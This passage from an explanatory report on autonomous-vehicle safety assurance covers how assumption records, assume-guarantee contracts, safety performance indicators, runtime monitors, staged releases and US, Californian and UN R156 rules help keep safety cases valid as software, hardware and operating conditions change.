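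The search needs a stopping point because every path eventually leads to "the vehicle is acceptably safe". *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Cârlan and colleagues, which found that change impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic and that people maintain safety cases mostly by hand, at high cost and with many errors. If an analysis flags half the safety case for every update, most people will soon stop reading it carefully.

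### When can a new part replace an old one?

Assume-guarantee contracts give the search a place to stop. A contract is a pair (A, G), and a component meets it if its behaviour satisfies G whenever its surroundings satisfy A. Suppose the old component had the contract (A, G) and the new one has (A′, G′). The new component can take the old one's place without any rechecking of its neighbours if

A ⇒ A′ and (A ∧ G′) ⇒ G

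where ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". In words, the new component may assume no more than the old one and must guarantee no less. The reasoning is short. The neighbours already satisfy A, so they also satisfy A′, and the new component therefore delivers G′. Together with A, this gives the neighbours everything in G that they relied on.

Suppose the perception team has promised a detection range of 60 m and retraining reduces the actual range to 55 m. The retrained detector guarantees less than the team promised, so it fails the rule. The vehicle may still be safe, but the planning team has to redo its calculation.

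The perception team could instead have promised only 50 m, its own pass mark in the earlier example, although the detector managed 60 m. A lower promise makes the detector easier to replace, and the retrained detector would have been a valid replacement. But the planner could then have counted on only 50 m, so the vehicle couldn't have used the extra range that its detector usually has. The lower promise would also have triggered the alarm earlier, because the vehicle needed 54 m with the slower response and the new tyres. Some engineers would have called this a false alarm, since the detector still managed 60 m.

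A better detector can also fail the rule. If a new model detects obstacles at 65 m but needs 60 milliseconds of processor time per frame instead of the old model's 40, it guarantees more but also assumes more, so the computing team has to confirm that the time is available.

For learned components, "guarantees no less" has to hold for every kind of obstacle and condition that matters, because a detector can keep the same average range but lose 30 m on pedestrians in dark clothes. Choosing these kinds is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a description of an office that lists only "doors" and "people" doesn't distinguish translucent doors, which lidar may fail to detect, from other doors, or children from adults. They also warn that too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

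Contracts can also be circular. For example, the detector's contract might guarantee 55 m only if the vehicle stays below 20 m/s, because its images blur at higher speeds, and the planner's contract might guarantee a speed below 20 m/s only if the detector delivers 55 m. If both fail at once, neither has broken its contract. Engineers can avoid this by making each guarantee depend only on what the other layer did a moment earlier, and then showing that both guarantees hold when the vehicle starts.

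### Parts designed for no particular vehicle

A supplier often develops a part before it knows which vehicle the part will go into. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that defines the ASIL ratings, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes a set of requirements and a design for the rest of the vehicle, develops the part to match, and passes the assumptions on with it. The integrator, which builds the part into a vehicle, has to check them. If one doesn't hold, the integrator can change the vehicle, have the part changed, or show by an impact analysis that the difference is harmless.

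An integrator's check can also go out of date. A carmaker could correctly accept a brake controller whose supplier assumed a driver at the pedal. If another company later turns the car into a robotaxi, nobody integrates the controller again, so nothing prompts a new check. The supplier's list of assumptions is therefore most useful inside the vehicle's safety case, where engineers can trace the decision to remove the driver back to the assumption it breaks. The list will still omit any assumptions the supplier didn't realise it was making.

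### A complete assumption record

Tracing a change back to an assumption takes more information than the one sentence that fits in a GSN oval. This record, again with illustrative values, covers the vehicle in the ladder example after its first three changes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The detector reports any stationary object at least 15 cm high in the vehicle's lane by the time it is 55 m away, in at least 99.9% of approaches |
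| Owner | Head of the perception team |
| Layers relying on it | Planning, for its speed limit of 20 m/s; operations staff, for their choice of roads |
| Why this value | The vehicle needs 54 m to stop, given a response time of 0.7 s and braking of 5 m/s², each of which has its own record |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent approaches to test objects without a late report |
| Valid versions | Detector 4.2 with the current camera, mounting and camera driver |
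| Valid ODD | Dry, level roads in daylight, up to 20 m/s |
| Threshold | 54 m, below which the vehicle can't stop in time from 20 m/s |
| Monitor | Daily check of the distance at which objects first appear in the object list; if it falls below 55 m, the duty manager lowers the top speed to 19 m/s within an hour |
| Changes that reopen it | Retraining; a new confidence threshold; a new camera or driver; less processor time; a longer response time; new tyres or brakes; a higher speed limit; a new city or season; any late detection in service |

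The 3,000 approaches come from the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence. The monitor entry follows *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other machines that act in the physical world. For each condition an operator monitors, the survey recommends stating the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event.

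The last row would have stopped the operations team in the earlier example. Raising the speed limit to 22 m/s reopens the record, and the new distance of 63.8 m exceeds the 55 m in the statement. The team would not have needed to know about the tyres or the extra model on the computer, because the records for braking and response time already contain the new values.

Precise wording makes it easier to notice when the meaning of a recorded value changes. If a new camera driver changes what the timestamp measures, "the timestamp is accurate to 10 ms" can still seem true, but "the timestamp gives the moment the shutter opened, to within 10 ms" becomes visibly false. If the robot arm's limit had been recorded as "2.5 cm per step", it would have been clear that a normalised value of 0.5 no longer matched it.

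### What does a new detector reopen?

Developers retrain perception models often, so rechecking the whole safety case each time would take a lot of work. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a GSN template that confines most of the rechecking to a few claims. For each hazard, the template multiplies three probabilities: that the vehicle gets into the dangerous scenario, that the detector then makes a dangerous series of errors, and that those errors lead to a crash. The probability of a dangerous series depends on how often the detector errs in single frames, which a team can measure on test data. After retraining, the team measures those error rates again and recalculates the claims that depend on them.

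Salay and colleagues applied the template to one hazard, a stopped car ahead of a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h. They used PointPillars, a lidar detector, and KITTI, a public dataset recorded by day in clear summer weather around Karlsruhe. Their tracker lost a car after nine missed frames in a row, and at the worst moment five more frames without braking would cause a crash. A crash would therefore occur only if the detector missed the stopped car in at least 14 of at most 55 frames.

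| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| The same, with an allowance for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 1.15 in 100,000 | 2.06 in 1,000 |

Weighting each kind of scene by how common it is gives about one dangerous series in 10,000 approaches. If there is one approach every 500 m and every dangerous series counts as a crash, the upper limit is one crash per 5,000 km. That limit is far too high to support a claim of safety. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because there were only 67 test frames. More test data from crowded streets would therefore lower the limit more than a better detector would.

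The detector was not retrained, but the formula shows how a worse one would change the limits. If it missed 8% of frames in ordinary scenes instead of 5.2%, the limit for those scenes would be about 60 times as high, and the overall limit more than seven times as high.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, and retraining can change whether they are. If a detector finds 19 cars out of 20 in every frame and the other car in none, it misses only 5% of frames. But its chance of missing a car 14 times is also 5%, which is more than 4,000 times the limit calculated for ordinary scenes. Salay and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for unusual-looking cars. A team using their template should therefore recheck both the number of misses and how they cluster after retraining.

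The template also assumes that all other components are "operating as designed". Suppose the tracking team redesigns its tracker to drop a car after five missed frames instead of nine. Ten misses are then enough for a crash, and the limit for ordinary scenes becomes nearly 300 times as high with the same detector. The assumption is still true as written, because the new tracker operates as designed. If the recorded assumption had been "the tracker keeps a car through eight missed frames", the redesign would have made it false, and the change would have led back to it.

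### Keeping the record up to date

Contracts can also show which values have little margin for change. In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, a doctoral thesis from Mälardalen University in Sweden, Jaradat (2018) uses them to identify the components most sensitive to a change, limit how far its effects spread, and compare design thresholds with operational data. In the original ladder example, the margin disappears if speed alone rises by 20%, detection range alone falls by 28%, or braking alone falls by a third, but response time could more than double before that happened. Speed has the smallest percentage margin, so a reviewer with limited time should check it first. Jaradat calls the finding that contracts help with maintenance preliminary and promising, but it is not a measured saving.

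Software can do part of the updating. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a tool that runs a model checker, which examines every behaviour a mathematical model allows, and turns the results into a GSN argument. The tool repeats both steps whenever an engineer saves the list of properties to check. They demonstrated it on a hypothetical robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store, slows down when the level is high and halts when it is critical.

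The framework around the tool adds tags to the diagram that link a claim to its monitor and estimate the effort needed to renew its evidence, so that after an update the team can decide what to redo first. But engineers still add these tags by hand, and the parts of the framework that would handle running robots and later updates are future work. The trigger may also miss some changes. As Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it, the assumed probability that the robot strays into a forbidden zone is part of the model, not the list of properties, so changing only that probability would apparently leave the old argument in place.

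Automation can also keep a wrong claim up to date. One property is described as meaning that warning-level radiation "always triggers" the robot's cautious mode, but its formula requires only that the robot is in that mode at some moment when radiation is at warning level. A robot that entered cautious mode at the first warning and ignored the second would pass, so someone still has to check that the formula matches the description.

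Current guidance is stronger on creating records than on maintaining them. SACE, which the University of York revised in July 2026, requires developers to state and validate their assumptions about where a system will operate, but its activities end before deployment. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) trace the remaining gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the safety arguments. They expect that combining extensions to conventional methods will only partly close these gaps.

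### Tracing a change or retesting everything

A company could revalidate the whole system for every release instead of tracing links. Tests can catch a problem that nobody has linked to the change, while tracing relies on every link being recorded. If four links connect a change to the claim it affects, and each has a 95% chance of being recorded, the whole path is recorded only 81% of the time.

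Automated tests are easy enough to run in full for every release, regardless of what the trace shows. Full revalidation is much harder when it includes expert review and enough driving to support a claim about deaths, which takes more than a year even for a fleet the size of Waymo's.

Repeating every test also repeats the assumptions in the tests. Rerunning Ariane 5's closed-loop simulations would not have revealed the fault, because they used a substitute for the unit that failed. If the documents had recorded which software depended on the trajectory, engineers might have traced the new trajectory to that software. Revalidation tied to software releases also misses other changes, such as when a garage fits different tyres or a manager sends the cars onto faster roads.

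*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to the machine's body, its physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. Retraining is hard to place in this scheme because a small adjustment to a model can have large effects on how it drives. It seems safer to treat retraining as a change to core behaviour until closed-loop tests suggest otherwise, and to use the trace to decide which human reviews to repeat and which tests are out of date.

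### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A trace can't lead to an assumption that was never recorded. This is a serious objection because several of the failures described earlier involved unrecorded assumptions. For example, Tesla's safety documents could have been perfectly linked and still contained nothing about waking from Sentry Mode.

Hazard analysis can reveal some of these assumptions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applying it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for reasons a controller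 might act in one of these unsafe ways, including an inaccurate model of the machine's state.

For Amazon's delivery drone, an analyst using the method would examine the command to stop the motors. Stopping them in the air is dangerous, and the software would do so if it wrongly determined that the drone had landed. This would lead the analyst to the assumption that an altitude of zero means the drone is on the ground. For Waymo's cars, the analyst would examine the command to move aside for a priority vehicle, which would be dangerous while a school bus has its stop arm out.

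These are easy successes because the answers were known beforehand. Tesla's fault is a harder test. Analysts would probably have asked what happens if the video networks deliver results irregularly, but would have had little reason to consider a chip waking from sleep. Still, if they had written down "results arrive at a steady pace", engineers could have tested that assumption after every kind of start.

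SACE uses a similar procedure. For each decision, the analyst tabulates the real situation, the machine's representation of it, and the actions open to the machine. For example, a robot with an object in its path can continue, slow down, go round the object or stop. If it has not detected it and continues, it will hit the object. Each row in which the representation differs from reality points to an assumption about perception. SACE also has analysts consider people and things that have no part in the robot's task, since designers easily forget them.

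The analysts' attitude also matters. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that teams sometimes draw a GSN diagram only to document decisions they have already made. They favour Assurance 2.0, in which the safety case includes "defeaters", explicit reasons why a claim might be false. The team must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Someone asked to defeat the claim "the drone has landed" has more reason to consider a bad altitude reading than someone asked to support it.

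Some assumptions will be discovered only once the system is in service. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, expect operation to invalidate some of a system's assumptions, and say that wrong assumptions about how people interact with the technology often lead to breakdowns. Incident reviews should therefore produce a new or corrected record of the assumption as well as a repair, and should search for related cases. After the school bus recall, for example, a reviewer could ask which other features can overrule a decision to stay stopped. Near misses, repeated retries and corrections by staff are also worth reviewing, because they can reveal wrong assumptions and are much more common than crashes.

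Two groups working separately can roughly estimate how many assumptions remain hidden. If one group lists 40 assumptions and the other lists 30, with 20 on both lists, the first group found two-thirds of what the second group found. If it also found two-thirds of all the assumptions, there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different assumptions, so about ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate treats every assumption as equally easy to find. An assumption that hardly anyone would think of, such as Tesla's, will usually be on neither list and so won't affect the estimate.

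## How can an operator detect that an assumption no longer holds?

Operators can rarely observe directly that an assumption has become false. To check whether "remote staff answer promptly" still holds, for example, a robotaxi company can measure how long each request waits. It also has to decide in advance how long is too long and what to do when a request exceeds that limit, which is why the assumption record has fields for a threshold and a monitor.

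### Thresholds tied to claims and assumptions

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) quotes the standard's definition of an SPI as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". A dashboard metric that lacks either a threshold or a link to a claim is therefore not an SPI. If an SPI crosses its threshold, the claim counts as false, even if no accident has happened.

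Suppose a safety case claims that remote staff answer at least 95% of requests within 30 seconds. The company could track the share of late answers over the last five minutes and stop sending out cars when it exceeds 5%. A daily average would react too slowly, because in the earlier example of a power cut, the backlog got halfway to its peak in about seven minutes and the cars would have blocked the junctions long before the alarm.

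Late answers are a leading indicator, which gives warning before any harm occurs. Lagging indicators count events such as collisions. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone don't satisfy UL 4600.

A claim can also be false while its SPI stays within limits. In January 2026, an agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The agent may well have answered quickly, and if so, an SPI that measured waiting time would have counted the answer as a success.

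In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) bases leading indicators on the assumptions identified by hazard analyses such as her STPA method. She defines a leading indicator as a sign that an assumption has failed, has become dangerously weak or is becoming more vulnerable. Each indicator includes the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. She wants the response planned in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings.

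Her main example is TCAS, a cockpit system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that at most 24 aircraft would be within 5 nautical miles, and many of its calculations depend on that figure. They also assumed that pilots would follow TCAS instructions over conflicting ones from an air traffic controller.

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after such a conflict. Leveson lists assumptions that had failed by then. Two controllers were supposed to be on duty, but this had not been the practice at night for some time. The airline was supposed to train its pilots to follow TCAS, but it had not done so for a long time. Apparently nobody was checking, though the staff rota and training records could have revealed both problems without any flight data.

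Here are three of these assumptions as indicators, with illustrative thresholds.

| Assumption | What to measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff answer promptly | Share of answers in the last five minutes that took over 30 seconds | 5% | Send out no more cars |
| At most 24 aircraft fly within 5 nautical miles | Highest number on radar each month | 20 | Recalculate the TCAS parameters |
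| Pilots know to follow TCAS | Pilots with no training on conflicting instructions in the past year | One | That pilot trains before flying again |

The threshold for aircraft is below the design limit because engineers need time to redo the calculations.

Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions that could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely they are to fail. She distrusts such estimates, and cites the batteries of the Boeing 787, for which the assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two events occurred in the first 52,000 hours.

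The drawback is a long list of indicators, since almost any assumption could fail. Leveson notes that NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the Columbia, and that none helped to predict the loss. She suggests ranking indicators by the severity of the hazard. That probably works less well for driverless cars, because so many assumptions about perception or braking could lead to a death if they failed.

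There is some evidence that a systematic search for indicators finds new ones. Leveson describes a trial of an STPA-based method at a drinking-water plant. It produced 43 warning signs, 37 of which the plant wasn't already using, and the managers adopted 14. The trial doesn't establish whether those 14 predict accidents.

### What should happen after an alarm?

Ratiu and colleagues list responses to an SPI violation that include driving more slowly, leaving certain areas and grounding the fleet. The company may also have to change the system or the safety case.

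*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) makes monitoring part of the safety argument's life cycle. A company adapts a general template to a particular vehicle and operational design domain (ODD), then keeps revising the argument while the vehicle is in service. When a safety performance indicator (SPI) crosses its threshold, engineers look for the root cause. They may then recalibrate the assumption or the threshold, or change the structure of the argument. If the template was at fault, they correct that too, so that later projects don't repeat the mistake.

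One example is an automated truck that drives between logistics centres and must not operate in heavy snow. One claim is that the truck detects snowfall correctly, and the safety performance indicator (SPI) for this claim could be the share of snowfalls that the truck misses. If that share is too high, the company might only need to adjust the threshold, or it might have to restrict the operational design domain (ODD) or fit different sensors. The truck can't calculate this SPI by itself because it records clear weather when it misses a snowfall, so someone has to compare its logs with weather station data or video.

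Adjusting the threshold is sometimes right, since the first value may have been a guess, but it is also the easiest way to stop an alarm. Leveson describes how the chemical plant at Bhopal in India turned off the refrigeration of a toxic chemical before the 1984 disaster. The plant then raised the alarm threshold to match the higher temperature, so the alarm could no longer give early warning. A threshold based on a calculation is harder to change. In the ladder example, the vehicle needs 54 m to stop, so anyone who wants to accept a shorter detection range has to change the speed, the brakes or the response time.

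### An aircraft that strays from the centreline

Small concessions can add up to a large risk before any accident happens. Denney and Pai (2024) call this practical drift in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. Their framework for dynamic assurance uses measurements taken in service to check whether the risk is still at the level the authorities approved.

In their example, an aircraft taxis along a runway by itself, using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. The hazard is leaving the side of the runway. One safeguard disengages the network when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation goes like this:

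1. Before service, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%.
2. The indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi runs at dusk on a wet runway.
3. To clear the runway faster, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. Denney and Pai keep counting failures against the original limit, and find four in ten runs.
4. Adding these runs to the tests gives (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 71.4%.
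5. They also raise their estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings, from 5% to 6.7%, because the safeguard must have been needed on the four runs where it failed.
6. With both new values, the risk model gives 2.4 runway departures per 100,000 taxi runs instead of 1.6.

The risk ratio (the current estimate divided by the approved one) is 1.49. The risk category is still "low", so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. If the operator then delays emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the approved figure, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

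Step 3 is the most useful idea because, if the operator had redefined "failure" to match the relaxed limit, it might not have counted some of the four failures.

The statistics are weaker. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would have a 47% chance of failing at least three times in ten runs, so the indicator would raise a false alarm almost half the time. It would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times, so the ratio of 1.49 could be random variation. Most of the increase also comes from the estimate for the markings, which rose by a third, while the safeguard's failure rate rose by only a seventh. And the calculation counts the other six runs as successes for the safeguard, but by the reasoning behind it, the markings may have been clear on those runs, in which case the safeguard failed every time it was needed.

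### How far must a fleet drive to notice a doubling?

Suppose a fleet brakes hard for no reason once per million kilometres, and a software update doubles that rate. Over 9 million kilometres the company would expect nine events at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If the events are independent, the number N follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of reaching an alarm threshold of 15 is

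P(N ≥ 15) = 1 − Σ e^(−m)·m^k/k!, summed over k from 0 to 14

where m is 9 or 18. Other thresholds trade false alarms against missed changes:

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm at the old rate | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 events | 12% | 91% |
| 15 events | 4% | 79% |
| 19 events | 0.2% | 44% |

A hundred cars that each drive 300 km a day would take 300 days to cover 9 million kilometres. Waymo's fleet, at its rate of February 2026, would take about ten days. But a company that size that releases new software every six weeks can complete this test within one release only for events that normally happen at least once per 4.3 million kilometres. At the human rate, the fleet would have to drive for about four years to reach nine expected deaths, so the company has to monitor more common events that tend to precede deaths.

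Larger changes can be detected much sooner. To detect a tenfold increase, the operator of the same fleet could set the alarm at four events in one million kilometres, with a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 99% chance of detection. But if the rate doubles halfway through the 9 million kilometres, the chance of reaching 15 events by the end is only 38%.

The 4% chance of a false alarm also applies to each indicator separately, so a company with 50 indicators would get about two false alarms every 9 million kilometres, or every ten days for a fleet like Waymo's. Raising all the thresholds to 19 would reduce this to about one every 12 weeks, but the company would miss more than half of the real doublings. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for a related problem, in which an SPI crosses its threshold again before anyone has finished analysing its last violation.

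It seems better to keep the lower threshold and make the first response a quick review of the recordings. An engineer can watch 15 recordings in an afternoon, and if nine of them show a school bus, nobody needs to wait for more data. The review also helps when events aren't independent. For example, the seven Waymo cars that entered construction zones on the same day would have supplied almost half the events needed for an alarm.

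### Monitors inside the vehicle

Fleet statistics can't prevent an imminent collision, so engineers use a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a learned controller normally drive and that a simpler controller with verified behaviour take over if the monitor detects a problem.

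The monitor also relies on assumptions. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, studied this in the CARLA simulator with a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. When the simulator gave the controllers the true positions, all 54 ended safely. With learned perception, only nine did, all in clear weather. The other five kinds of weather were deliberately extreme, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary driving.

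Miao and colleagues' correction method leaves the perception model unchanged. They recorded the model's reports alongside the true positions, then trained a second network to turn each report into a set of states that the car might really be in. As the car drives, the software picks the most dangerous state in the set, such as the one that puts the car closest to the vehicle ahead, and steers and brakes as if that state were real. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

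The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened those journeys by only 2.8% on average. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was outside the set, which violated the assumption behind the proof. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. For a car that makes ten estimates a second, the assumption would therefore fail nearly once a second if the misses were evenly spread. Most of those misses must have been harmless, because otherwise far more scenarios would have been unsafe.

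| Steering controller | Safe with learned perception | Safe with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 3 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Stanley | 3 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Kinematic | 3 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

A team that tested the correction only with the kinematic controller would have found no failures. Switching to the Pure Pursuit controller would then make half the scenarios unsafe, even with the same perception model and correction. This may be because Pure Pursuit takes the car into positions that were rare in the recordings.

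The car can't detect these failures as it drives, because it would have to know the true state. An operator could check afterwards by calculating more accurate positions from the full recording and counting how often they fall outside the set. That count could be an SPI for the monitor. The check is especially important after retraining, because the set describes the errors of the old perception model. Zheng and colleagues similarly want engineers to version and revise interface contracts together with the model, its training data and the ODD.

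### Silent running and staged release

Before a new version takes control, a company can also look for failed assumptions by running it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records what it would have done while the old version drives. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with being the first to propose this explicitly for mass-produced cars, as a way of selecting useful data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline and simulator tests and before a canary release, in which a small part of the fleet uses the new version. Full release follows only once the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to go back to the old version.

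Live data exposes faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared isolated tests with silent running on live data for updates to embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. In each run of the experiment, silent running found an average of 17 additional cases of what the paper calls policy drift. It also found eight cases of unstable retrying, a fault that depended on live timing and never appeared in the isolated tests. The isolated tests were better at finding stalls and caught every case in which an agent had become worse at recovering from errors, so neither method could replace the other.

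Silent running is a form of open-loop testing, because the new version's choices have no effect. If it would have braked two seconds earlier, nobody finds out how the driver behind would have reacted. Silent running also needs computing power. *Considerations about Continuous Experimentation for Resource-Constrained Platforms in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2017) points out that a company can't add hardware to a car after delivery the way it adds servers to a website. A second model on the same computer could slow down the one that is driving and so break the response-time assumption. If engineers give the silent version only leftover processor time, they learn little from its timing.

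A staged release does test an update's consequences, but it tests them on real streets. Tesla's faulty 2021 update led to up to 39 reports in about two days. If Tesla had first sent it to 1% of the same cars, the chance of receiving at least one report in that time would have been about 32%. With 10% of the cars, the chance would have been 98%.

The following judgements about earlier cases are inferences, since nobody has tested them.

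| Failed assumption | Would silent running reveal it? | Would release to a tenth of the fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| A car waiting for a school bus doesn't judge itself to be in the way | Probably, if someone reviews the cases in which only the new version would move off | Slowly, with one police citation expected every seven or eight weeks |
| Tesla's video networks run steadily after every start | No, because two versions of the firmware can't run the same chips at once | Very probably |
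| A normalised command of 0.5 moves the robot arm 2.5 cm | Only if engineers compare movements in centimetres | Yes, if someone measures the arm's speed |
| Remote staff can keep up during a power cut | No, because there is no new version | No, for the same reason |

Waymo's whole fleet took weeks to expose the school bus fault, so a trial on a tenth of it would have been a poor way to detect the problem. To test the remote staff, the company would need a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars send help requests at once. Both methods also miss conditions that don't occur during the trial, so a trial that ends in July can't test an assumption about snow.

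### When the indicator itself changes

Many indicators depend on the software they are supposed to check. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses per million kilometres, and the cars' perception system detects 90 of them. After an update, the cars have 120 near misses over the same distance, but the system detects only 72. Recorded near misses have fallen by 20% while actual near misses have risen by 20%, and a manager who sees only the recorded figure will probably conclude that the update made the cars safer.

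According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires companies to consider updating their safety performance indicators (SPIs) when they analyse the safety impact of a software update, and to link SPI data to the configuration that produced it. Denney and Pai, by contrast, keep the old metric after the operator relaxes a safeguard. Both approaches are sensible, and a company can use the old and new definitions side by side for a while. But even under the old definition, numbers from before and after the update are comparable only if the measuring instrument hasn't changed either. For near misses, the company could process recordings from both periods with the same software, kept separate from the system being updated, or use a sensor that the update doesn't affect.

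Events that nobody thought to count are harder to detect. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the safety performance indicators (SPIs) already in use. One tracks accidents that happened without any lower-level SPI crossing its threshold first, which suggests that the company was monitoring the wrong things. Another tracks violations that continue after the company has responded, as the illegal school bus passes did after Waymo's update. Ratiu and colleagues present these meta-SPIs as a starting point and have not yet validated them.

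A company can use its incident reports to estimate roughly how likely the next report is to have a new cause. If reviewers have sorted 200 reports by cause, and six causes have appeared only once, the chance is about six in 200, or 3%. This estimate covers only events that lead to a report, and in Austin much of the outside evidence about Waymo came from the school district's own cameras. A company entering a new city could ask in advance which local organisations keep records of their own, starting with the schools and the fire department.

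## What must a developer show regulators when a deployed system changes?

Whether a regulator hears about a change before it reaches the road depends on the country and the kind of change. Most rules leave the first judgement to the developer. Under American federal law, Waymo didn't need anyone's permission to release its new prediction method in August 2025. In Europe, a carmaker that alters approved software may have to go back to the authority that approved it, but the carmaker first assesses whether it must.

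### The United States and California

Under federal law, as restated in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*, a manufacturer must certify that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards or has an exemption before selling it for use on American public roads. Under this self-certification system, a company can release new driving software without NHTSA's approval, and no federal standard specifies how well the software must predict what a school bus will do.

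NHTSA relies mainly on recalls. Under a federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 573, a manufacturer must file a report within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. The report identifies the vehicles, describes the defect and the remedy, and sets out the events that led to the determination. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative. If it doubts that a remedy was adequate, it can open a recall query, as it did over Waymo's school bus fix.

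The five days start when the company itself determines that there is a defect, and the company can send out the remedy before it files. Waymo had updated all its cars by 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the school bus recall. The company also doesn't have to name the assumption that failed, and Waymo left the cause field blank in its flood recall.

California requires a permit as well. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs approval in advance for seven kinds of change:

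- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph above the permitted one
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on fog or snow
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For any of these, the company must submit an updated safety case. Unless it runs heavy trucks or low-speed vehicles, it must also test for at least 25,000 autonomous miles on public roads. That distance can reveal only frequent faults. At the rate Waymo received school bus citations, about one such test in 60 would have produced a citation.

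A software update is not on the list by itself. In the ladder example, four changes together used up the stopping distance. Three of them (the extra model on the computer, the new tyres and the retrained detector) would not have needed approval. The fourth raised the speed limit by about 4.5 mph, which is below the 15 mph threshold, so it would have needed approval only if the faster roads were a new type of road or were outside the permitted area. Fleet growth isn't on the list either, though it made Waymo's confirmation requests harder to handle during the San Francisco power outage.

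Once the cars are in service, a company must also send the state DMV its Part 573 reports on the day it files them with NHTSA, along with its federal crash reports, and must report its mileage and any immobilised vehicles every quarter. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an apparent traffic violation. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

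The DMV can ask which software version was running during an incident. But the mileage reports give totals by vehicle, not by release, so officials can't tell from them alone whether the newest release has a higher rate of incidents.

Since July 2026, companies running light driverless vehicles have had to make one assumption about remote staff explicit by certifying that they will answer the emergency services' telephone line within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco outage, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. The requirement doesn't cover the cars' requests to remote staff for help.

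### UN Regulation 156 on software updates

Under type approval, an authority assesses a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. An update after the sale can change a car so that it no longer matches the approved type. UN Regulation 156 addresses this problem. It came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the regulation covers both workshop and over-the-air updates.

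The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, valid for at most three years. This is a set of procedures that an authority assesses, and for each update the manufacturer must use them to:

1. identify the vehicles that will receive the update and confirm that it is compatible with them;
2. identify which other systems depend on the updated one;
3. assess whether the update affects any approved system, or anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation;
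4. record the results, so that the authority can inspect them.

If an update affects an approval, the manufacturer has to apply for an extension or a new approval before releasing it. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update without applying.

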